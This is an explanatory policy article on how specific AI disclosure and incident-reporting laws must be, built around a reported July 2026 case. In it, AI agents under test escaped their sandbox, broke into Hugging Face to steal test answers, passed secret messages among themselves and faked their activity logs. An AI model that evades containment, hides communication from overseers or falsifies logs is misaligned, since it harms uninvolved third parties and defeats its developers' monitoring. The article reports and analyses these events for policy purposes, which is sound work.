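# How specific must mandatory disclosure of frontier AI deployments and incidents be?

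## What the disclosure laws require and where they can be vague

Frontier AI disclosure laws require developers of the most capable AI models to publish information about them and report serious incidents to a government office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union's AI Act contains related duties. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. These laws require precise facts for some disclosures but accept general descriptions for others.

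A company could say publicly that its models sometimes behave unexpectedly in tests without reporting that a particular model had entered another firm's servers. A similar case arose in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (quoted the next day in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). His sentence does not identify the model, the victim or the date. A statement from OpenAI (2026) on July 21 named Hugging Face, and five weeks later OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

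California's law requires a report only if an event meets its narrow definition of a reportable incident. If such an event does, Altman's sentence cannot serve as the report, which must give a date, a reason why the event qualifies and a description, and must go to a state office.

### Who has to disclose

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat the main definitions in California's SB 53 almost word for word. The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA, a public database of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

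A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A model that only the company's own staff use is therefore not deployed, however much they use it.

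Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

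### Four duties

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its handling of risk from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. The framework is the most general of the required documents because it covers all of a company's frontier models.

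Before or when a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card, a developer's own published account of one model's tests, risks and safeguards, meets the requirement if it contains all this information.

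Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The term covers four kinds of event, most of which involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. Members of the public may also file reports.

A large frontier developer must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
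|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | "describes how" the developer "approaches" ten topics | "describes in detail how" it "handles" the same ten | California's wording, but only from January 2028 |
| Report for each model | Public, at or before deployment | Same | Same, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Incident report | To the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | To the state emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours |
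| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |

The phrase "in detail" in New York's law is the only wording in the three laws that explicitly requires a fuller framework than the others do. Nobody has had to enforce this difference yet because the New York law is not in force.

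By default, the EU AI Act treats models trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, as posing systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice adds safety frameworks and model reports, which go to the regulator.

### Five points on which a rule can be specific or vague

- The thing reported on may be a company, a model, a use or an event. "We test our models for hacking ability" describes a company, while "this model, released in May, broke out of its test environment" describes a model and an event.
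- The trigger is the condition that makes a report compulsory. The release of a new model is easy to recognize. A "substantially modified" model is not, and SB 53 has each large developer explain in its own framework how it decides when a change is big enough.
- The required contents are the particulars a report must include. "The release date" has one right answer, whereas a "summary" of a risk assessment could run to forty pages of scores or to a paragraph, since the statute sets no minimum.
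- The recipient may be the public, a regulator or the affected party. SB 53 makes model reports public but exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and none of the three state laws requires a developer to warn the firm or person its model has harmed.
- The deadline may be fixed, as with "within 15 days of discovering" an incident, or loose, as with "another reasonable schedule" for internal-use summaries.

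A rule can be strict on one of these points and loose on another. In California, a company that publishes a detailed, candid blog post about a reportable incident, naming the model and the victim, must still file a report with Cal OES. If an incident falls outside the law's definition, the company does not have to file an incident report and may describe the event as vaguely as it likes or not at all.

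The one general limit on what a company may say is that all three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A vague statement is hard to prove false. It is less clear from the text whether such a statement could be misleading if the company knew of a specific event and chose general words to cover it.

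From January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form, so the public will mostly see general information about incidents.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. It would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training a model, to be able to shut the model down completely and to undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that rules for such a new technology had to be adaptable.

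Newsom then convened a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, based on an ethos it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the state trusts companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies get the means to check.

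Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the group's recommendations in July 2025. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the bill turned voluntary promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Lawmakers then removed much of its detail before passing it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the September draft, lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped audits that would have begun in 2030, limited some categories of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, replaced public risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries, and simplified the disclosure requirements. SB 53 also leaves out the requirements to disclose testing that were in the vetoed SB 1047, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's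 SB 53*. By the committee's account, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

New York's legislature had passed its own bill that June, which would have banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The final version, dated March 27, 2026 in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaced the ban with text very similar to California's. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. It was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

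Congress has passed no comparable law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states in early December 2026 as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), the bill would create national versions of all four duties. The bill would also require a Commerce Department official to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and criteria for when a model counts as substantially modified, within 180 days. Both are among the looser points in SB 53.

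The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties in this area. By November Trahan had changed course, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that stronger state laws would survive under her new outline. The outline would also expand incident reporting, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and Obernolte had not signed on to it. A narrower bill went to a House committee in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026).

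### How much detail to demand

The argument for requiring specifics is that outsiders know far less about a model than its developer does. California's working group compared AI developers with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison supports making companies disclose what their own research finds, though it fits less well with developers who already publish long system cards. The Assembly committee's other complaint, which is more modest and probably more accurate, is that developers' reports vary so much in depth that readers may wrongly conclude that some models are inherently safer than others. The legislature wrote a similar finding into SB 53 and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The seven plain facts in a transparency report meet that description, but the risk summaries, where reporting was uneven, do not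 have to follow a common format.

Specific disclosures are also easier to check. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If enforcement does work that way, precise wording matters more, because a former employee can contradict a company's claim that it ran a certain test on a certain model in May but would struggle to disprove a claim that it tests rigorously. Illinois's auditors will be better able to check claims because they get access to unredacted documents.

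Precise disclosure can expose a developer's trade secrets, and a precise account of how a model escaped a test environment could help an attacker. The state laws let a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential. Secrecy is therefore a reason to choose carefully who receives a disclosure, but a much weaker reason to let a company write in generalities. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they may not notice what a vague sentence leaves out. The remaining risk is that a state office might leak its files or lose them to hackers.

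Cost is the industry's other main objection. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. His association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what it costs a company with $500 million in revenue to put a model's name and a date in a report. Reporting the same incident to three states on two different deadlines is a nuisance, but it takes much less work than investigating the incident.

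The strongest objection to detailed rules is that they age quickly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules can entrench ineffective policies and late ones leave society exposed. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who wants his own state to require safety protocols and incident reports, made a related point when he opposed a three-year federal freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The objection applies to writing particular tests or scores into a statute, but much less to asking which model was involved, what happened and when, because those questions will still make sense as models change.

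A precise rule such as the 10^26 threshold can become outdated. The Assembly committee expected that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power, so SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also list how detailed a framework should be among the choices that remain open. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works at Cal OES.

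## The Hugging Face breach and California's definition of a reportable incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, and its post described more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. It had been testing several models' hacking ability internally, including the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Once the models reached the internet, they entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test.

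OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure their full ability. Nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. Most accounts put the number of models at two, though KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three.

The account of the breach changed over the next few weeks. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, quotes a Politico article that counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, so the intrusion had gone on for days. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to a September 9 summary in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site,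 agents (running copies of the models, each working on a task) had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

The day before its July 21 statement, OpenAI described a different escape, in which an unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub. On July 30, Anthropic said a review of its own tests had found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' systems. Meta also made a disclosure around the same time.

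SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then. Whether OpenAI owed California a report depends on the law's definition of a critical safety incident. If it did owe one and had discovered the incident by the day the incident became public, the 15-day reporting deadline was no later than August 5.

### The categories that need actual harm

The text of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event has to fit only one of them.

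- Stolen or altered weights: "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, if death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- Loss of control: "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- Deception: a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, under further conditions.

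The weights category covers someone gaining access to a model's weights. In July, OpenAI's models instead gained access to another company's computers. Hugging Face stores models for other people, so the agents might in principle have reached a set of weights there, but the incident would still fall outside the category because nobody was killed or injured.

Most people would describe the breach as a loss of control, a phrase SB 53 does not define. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told California legislators on August 10 that the phrase has both technical and legal meanings, and that the company considers, among other things, whether a model was still directed at its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it. A company could use those criteria to argue that models searching for the answers to their test were still doing their task, though recklessly. It would not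 need that argument under California's definition, because a developer does not have to report even a complete loss of control under this heading if nobody is hurt.

A single broken arm is enough to meet the injury requirement, which makes it easier to meet than people often suggest, but financial loss doesn't meet it, however large.

The catastrophic harm category is the only one of the three in which monetary damage counts. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both a type of conduct and a scale of harm. The breach fits the conduct part in two ways, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But it falls far short of the required scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

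SB 53 defines the risk as one of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, so "harm resulting from the materialization" of that risk requires casualties or losses on that scale. Lesser damage does not qualify, even if it follows from a model doing one of the listed things. An autonomous attack that destroyed $900 million of property and injured nobody would therefore fall outside all three of these categories.

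Lawmakers chose this result when they amended the bill to require actual harm. The same amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

### The deception category

Only the deception category requires no victim, so it is the only one that could have covered the breach. It applies only if a frontier model used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" does not count, and what the model did must be something that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

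Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article published on the legal site Lawfare a few days after OpenAI's statement. They thought the breach might meet any one of the conditions but found it far less clear that it met them all, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer will matter there too from January.

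Arnold and Llerena saw a case for calling the incident deception, because the models had tried to complete their developer's test with stolen information after getting past its restrictions. But it was unclear what deception means for an AI agent, particularly if it depends on intention or an attempt to conceal. The agents may simply have used every means available to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

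The findings from late August largely resolve that question. A faked log is a plain case of concealment, and developers use logs for monitoring. The statute's use of the word "techniques" also helps, because a reader can identify a technique from what a model did without deciding whether the model has intentions.

The condition still calls for conduct that both deceives the developer and subverts its controls. Breaking out of a test environment subverts the controls but does not in itself deceive anyone. Handing in stolen answers deceives the developer about a test score, but need not affect its controls. The faked logs are the best candidate for conduct that does both. Whether they qualify would depend partly on what the false entries concealed and whether anyone at OpenAI was relying on those logs for monitoring.

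SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only to an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. Press accounts have gone furthest from the text on this point. KQED wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local described SB 53 as covering incidents outside an evaluation. Companies do build tests that tempt a model to lie to researchers, and a state office has little use for a report every time the model does. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's test instead used a benchmark called ExploitGym to draw out hacking ability on a specific task in a controlled setting, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it with an attack on a real company in mind.

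OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is meant to make models defeat security controls, so defeating controls is "this behavior". That reading is strained because the sentence concerns the developer's own controls, and the test asked the models to attack something else. It would also exempt, by implication, the setting in which companies run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards, which would be odd for a safety law.

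Arnold and Llerena thought the remaining condition, on catastrophic risk, was the most difficult to satisfy. The statute gives no baseline for "increased" and no measure for "materially". They pointed out that the breach caused limited financial harm and no injury, far short of mass casualties. They conceded that autonomous hacking skill makes an agent's potential actions more consequential, but said the same is true of most improvements in AI.

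The word "demonstrates" supports a reading more favorable to reporting, in which an event can demonstrate increased risk by giving people reason to think the danger is greater than they had believed. Here models did two of the things that SB 53 lists as routes to catastrophe, with nobody directing them, against a company that had nothing to do with the test. The safeguards on OpenAI's released products do not defeat this argument. Catastrophic risk under SB 53 can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so what an unreleased model does in a laboratory counts.

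Given the August findings, the breach meets the evaluation condition on a fair reading and probably meets the deception condition. Whether it meets the risk condition is arguable. A lawyer could in good conscience have advised OpenAI either to file or not to file, and the company had a reason to prefer not to. A report must explain why the incident qualifies, so OpenAI would have had to tell the state in writing that its model had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

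### The August 10 hearing

Two Assembly committees had already scheduled a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity when the news broke. The transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), contains some garbled names and misattributed answers, but the exchanges about SB 53 are easy to follow.

Lindsay told the committees that three unusual conditions had coincided: the agents had improvised a way of passing information between test runs, one of the models was highly persistent, and OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards. The company had found no evidence that the agents reached its own customers' data, or reached Hugging Face's customers' data on a broad scale. It had halted the tests, redesigned its test environment and brought in outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike, to review billions of recorded agent actions.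 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, then raised what she saw as the gaps in SB 53. Lindsay said he was not a policy expert and could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation continued.

Jonathan Snow, who runs the homeland security division at Cal OES, said there was no attacker in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He said the companies were training or testing their own systems, and the affected businesses were unaware of it. He called these the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into the live systems of uninvolved parties by themselves. He also said OpenAI had detected similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the breach, and the problem remained when the agents reached a third party.

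Snow acknowledged to the committees that the state had learned all this from the companies' "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation." His office had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and was writing procedures for handling the reports it might get.

Cal OES has set up a secure online portal where developers and members of the public can file those reports. Bauer-Kahan asked whether any had come in. Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. He did not say how many reports had been filed, and she moved on. The reports are confidential, but giving their number would not have revealed their contents. An official figure may not be available until Cal OES publishes its first annual summary.

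It is unclear whether Snow meant a threshold for the company, which would imply that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI at all, or one for the event. Mission Local took him to mean the event, which fits with his office having just briefed the developers on their duties. Bauer-Kahan's next question did not clarify this, because she listed computing, spending and harm thresholds as though a single incident had to pass them all.

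| Account of the law | Text of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Bauer-Kahan: the bill defines loss of control as something reasonably foreseeable to lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The bill does not define loss of control. One death or bodily injury makes it reportable. Foreseeability and the two large figures belong to the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Bauer-Kahan: a reportable case would have to meet the computing threshold, the "spend" threshold, and either 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | Computing power determines which models and developers the law covers. The money test is revenue, and it plays no part in incident reporting, which is a duty of every frontier developer |
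| California Assembly background paper: developers must report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage | The list leaves out deception, which requires no harm |

The omission in the last row matters most, because the legislators' briefing left out the deception category, the only one that might have applied to the event they had come to discuss. KQED's July account and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), published in September, also left it out. Anyone who relied on these summaries would have thought the law plainly did not cover the breach, but the statute leaves that open to argument. Snow did not mention the deception category either, and he gave no reasons for his conclusion.

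Even after the corrections, Bauer-Kahan was right to say that the law left "gaping holes", because an attack could be very serious and still do less than $1 billion in damage. She also told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts had probably been more useful to the state than anything SB 53 would have produced. Jeff Gonzalez, another member, was unhappy that legislators were hearing about incidents only afterwards. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass incident reports on to the legislature, but only after someone files them.

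### Whether the trigger asks for too much

A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local in writing that SB 53 does not require companies to report every security problem to the state. This position makes some sense, because AI companies lose passwords and fall for phishing emails like any other business, and an office that received a report each time would be slower to notice a serious one. The legislature had also narrowed the definition deliberately, and an agency that broadened it again would undo the compromise that got the bill signed. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom added that the drafters had always meant SB 53 to change as threats evolved.

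The Hugging Face breach should not be grouped with the phishing emails, because an AI company was the source of the attack and another company was the victim. Snow himself had explained that such events differ from the cyber threats he usually briefed legislators on because no human had directed them. A rule could cover events that no human directed and still leave out nearly every ordinary security incident at an AI company. Cal OES's sentence is a good answer to people who want everything reported, but few of the law's critics want that.

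Arnold and Llerena make a more specific objection. A developer has to report a case of deception only if the model deceived it outside an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. They argue that the law therefore makes companies establish these facts before they have to report anything. Often nobody can know them without an investigation, and the purpose of incident reporting is to find them out.

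OpenAI had the logs and the models, and it could question its own staff. Yet twenty days after its public statement, and five days after the latest possible reporting deadline, its representative told legislators that the company could not yet classify the event. He was a security specialist and may have been cautious for legal reasons. Still, the best evidence of deception, that the agents had faked logs, became public only near the end of August.

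SB 53 lets a developer amend its first report if it learns more, but this helps only once a report is due. The 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident", and a company can argue that it has not discovered one until it has established every condition in the definition. On that reading, a slow investigation postpones the deadline, and a company that never checks whether its agents deceived it never has a deadline. A regulator would presumably answer that discovering the event is enough. The statute does not specify which reading is correct.

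Arnold and Llerena's claim that the conditions were unknowable would be weaker if OpenAI could judge them, since a developer knows much more than the public does. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and Snow testified about earlier misbehavior, so by July the company may have known enough to judge whether its models were deceiving it. The state would be no better off, though, because the only party able to judge the conditions would be the one that has to file.

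For now the state depends on what companies choose to publish, and the summer's record is mixed. OpenAI published a good deal, which prompted others to act. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's disclosure led her company to go back through about 141,000 test logs, where it found three cases of its own. Anthropic might not have looked otherwise. This is a reason to want more of these events reported, even if each report is short.

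However, OpenAI made its statement five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, and nobody can say whether it would have made one if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Mission Local reports that in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. In July, KQED had asked how often models had escaped at companies that decided not to disclose it, and wrote that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

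Even the most thorough account available, by METR and Redwood Research, depended on OpenAI's permission. The company limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed, at its request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

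### The investigations and the October review

By August 4, without waiting for an incident report, a group of 15 state attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa had written to Sam Altman telling OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They accused the company of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" and wrote that it may have violated state and federal law. Their examples were consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, which apply to businesses of every kind. Such a letter proves nothing by itself, but it makes deleting materials risky for the company.

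California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation and sued OpenAI in November. CalMatters described the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, ties the suit specifically to the Hugging Face attacks. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for key records, with little success according to Mission Local.

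Investigators and courts can get answers that no incident report would contain. Arnold and Llerena listed some that mattered in July, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it warned the companies affected. But officials can investigate only events they have heard about, and they heard about this one because Hugging Face and then OpenAI decided to publish.

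On September 18, Newsom ordered two state agencies, including Cal OES, to recommend changes to SB 53 by November 16, including a way to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to what companies must report. He came close to conceding that the existing definition had missed something, although his office had dismissed much the same criticism earlier that month. By then OpenAI's leaders were also asking for a stronger SB 53. Wiener, who wrote the law, still defends it, though he believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

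At the California Assembly's "Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53" on October 27, legislators questioned company executives and experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents, according to Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, published by PBS KVIE's news service, Abridged. Bauer-Kahan said it was unacceptable to let companies put these models "into the wild" and then live with the consequences. She promised a comprehensive package of bills once the legislature was back in session. "Into the wild" describes a released product better than this breach, which began inside a company's own test and involved a model that the public could not use. Bills focused on releases would miss similar incidents.

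Earlier that month Anthropic had written to Newsom that, among other things, courts should have the authority to block AI programs that pose severe risks. In November Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that one of California's remaining tasks was to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That month Newsom's panel of experts also recommended widening the range of incidents that companies must report and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. None of this is law yet, and the legislature does not return until December 7.

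## What an incident report must say in California, New York and Illinois

Newsom's panel of experts would have companies report more kinds of incident, and sooner. Neither change alone would add to what a report must say. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 on incident reports, sets those requirements. The legal research site Counsel Stack has the full text.

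### The four items

The section instructs Cal OES to set up a reporting channel that includes four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident"
- whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model"

Explaining why the event qualifies as an incident is the only part that may take much work, depending on the kind of incident. If a loss of control injured or killed someone, the company can repeat the statutory category, so the report can be shorter than one about deception. If a model deceived its developer, for example by faking a log, the company has to explain what the deception was, which controls it defeated, why the event was not part of a test for deception and how it shows increased catastrophic risk.

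SB 53's phrase "short and plain statement" also appears in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which use it for the statement of a claim in the complaint that begins a lawsuit. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that labels and a recital of the legal elements are not enough to meet that rule. A California court could read SB 53 the same way and expect some facts. But section 22757.13 does not refer to the federal rule, and a court might think that a notice to an emergency office needs less than a complaint does.

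The list leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. A company need not name the model, identify anyone the model harmed, or give the cause of the incident. It also need not say when and how it found out, whether the danger is over, what it has done to prevent a repeat, or whom Cal OES should contact. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, incident reporting exists so that the state can track severe events and respond promptly. Leaving out the model's name hinders tracking most. If one model injures someone in March and someone else in May, both reports could satisfy the list without revealing that the same model was responsible.

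The four items are requirements for the reporting channel that Cal OES must build. The sentence that requires developers to use it sets a deadline and names a recipient but doesn't list what a report must contain, so in practice developers will fill in whatever fields the portal presents. Because the channel must "include" the four items, Cal OES could probably add other questions, such as the model's name, without new legislation, but it is doubtful that developers would have to answer them. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which leads to the portal, lists the kinds of report that people can submit and refers them to the bill for more information.

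Members of the public report through the same channel. Someone whose business was damaged by a model would have to explain why the event meets the legal definition and state whether it involved internal use, but an outsider will seldom know either.

### Deadlines, corrections and confidentiality

If a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, SB 53 requires it to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, rather than the usual 15 days. That authority can be a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, and need not be Cal OES. The law doesn't specify what the urgent notice must contain. This makes sense when people may need to evacuate, but a developer could comply without mentioning that an AI model caused the danger.

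Amending a report is optional. A company could report one injury, learn a week later that the same incident had hurt five other people, and leave its report unchanged. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a company that wrote something it knew to be wrong, but it would be harder to apply to a report that was accurate when filed.

The reports are exempt from the public records law, so journalists and injured people cannot get them through a records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Sharing is optional under the statute, though CalMatters reported in December 2025 that legislators and Newsom would receive the reports,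 possibly in redacted form. The statute does not list private companies as recipients, so Cal OES has no clear way to pass a report to a business that a model harmed or to others with the same weakness.

The yearly anonymized report, due from January 1, 2027, goes to the legislature and the governor and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so an outsider's warning may never be counted in the yearly report.

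Cal OES can only aggregate entries that it can compare. In the four items, those are the date, the statutory category and the yes or no on internal use. The rest is free text, and because few companies train frontier models, Cal OES would have to remove most of it to keep a company's identity hidden. If it has reviewed only two or three incidents, the yearly report may contain only a few numbers.

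### The shortest report that would comply

Suppose that on March 2, 2027, a company is using an unreleased frontier model as an agent to look after its own servers. The agent gets onto the internet against its instructions, enters the network of a warehouse operator and restarts a stopped conveyor belt, which breaks a worker's wrist. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the company owes a report in California and, assuming the other two laws cover its activities, in New York and Illinois. It could file this:

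- Date: March 2, 2027.
- Reasons it qualifies: Loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury.
- Description: A model acted outside its permitted environment and injured a person.
- Internal use: Yes.

The answers total 25 words and address every item. Section 22757.13 sets no minimum length and contains no procedure for returning a thin report, though an official could object that the description barely adds to the reasons.

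After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed twelve groups of questions that they thought stronger rules could help answer. The first four, taken from the AI researcher Stephen Casper, are about how impressive or alarming the event was. The rest are about the company's precautions and whether the systems are safe now. The 25-word report leaves all twelve unanswered. The "yes" on internal use gives a hint about one of them, because models used internally may run with fewer safeguards, but it doesn't show that this model did.

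The same company could have written a better description in the same box:

> We were using an agent, running on an unreleased model, to manage our own servers. It got through a misconfigured gateway and restarted a stopped conveyor at Example Freight, breaking a worker's wrist. Our monitoring caught the agent after forty minutes. We shut it down ten minutes later, phoned Example Freight that afternoon and have suspended this use of the model. We do not yet know why the agent left its task.

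This is still short and plain at 70 words. The table applies Arnold and Llerena's questions, reworded for the warehouse case, to the longer version.

| Question | 70-word description |
|---|---|
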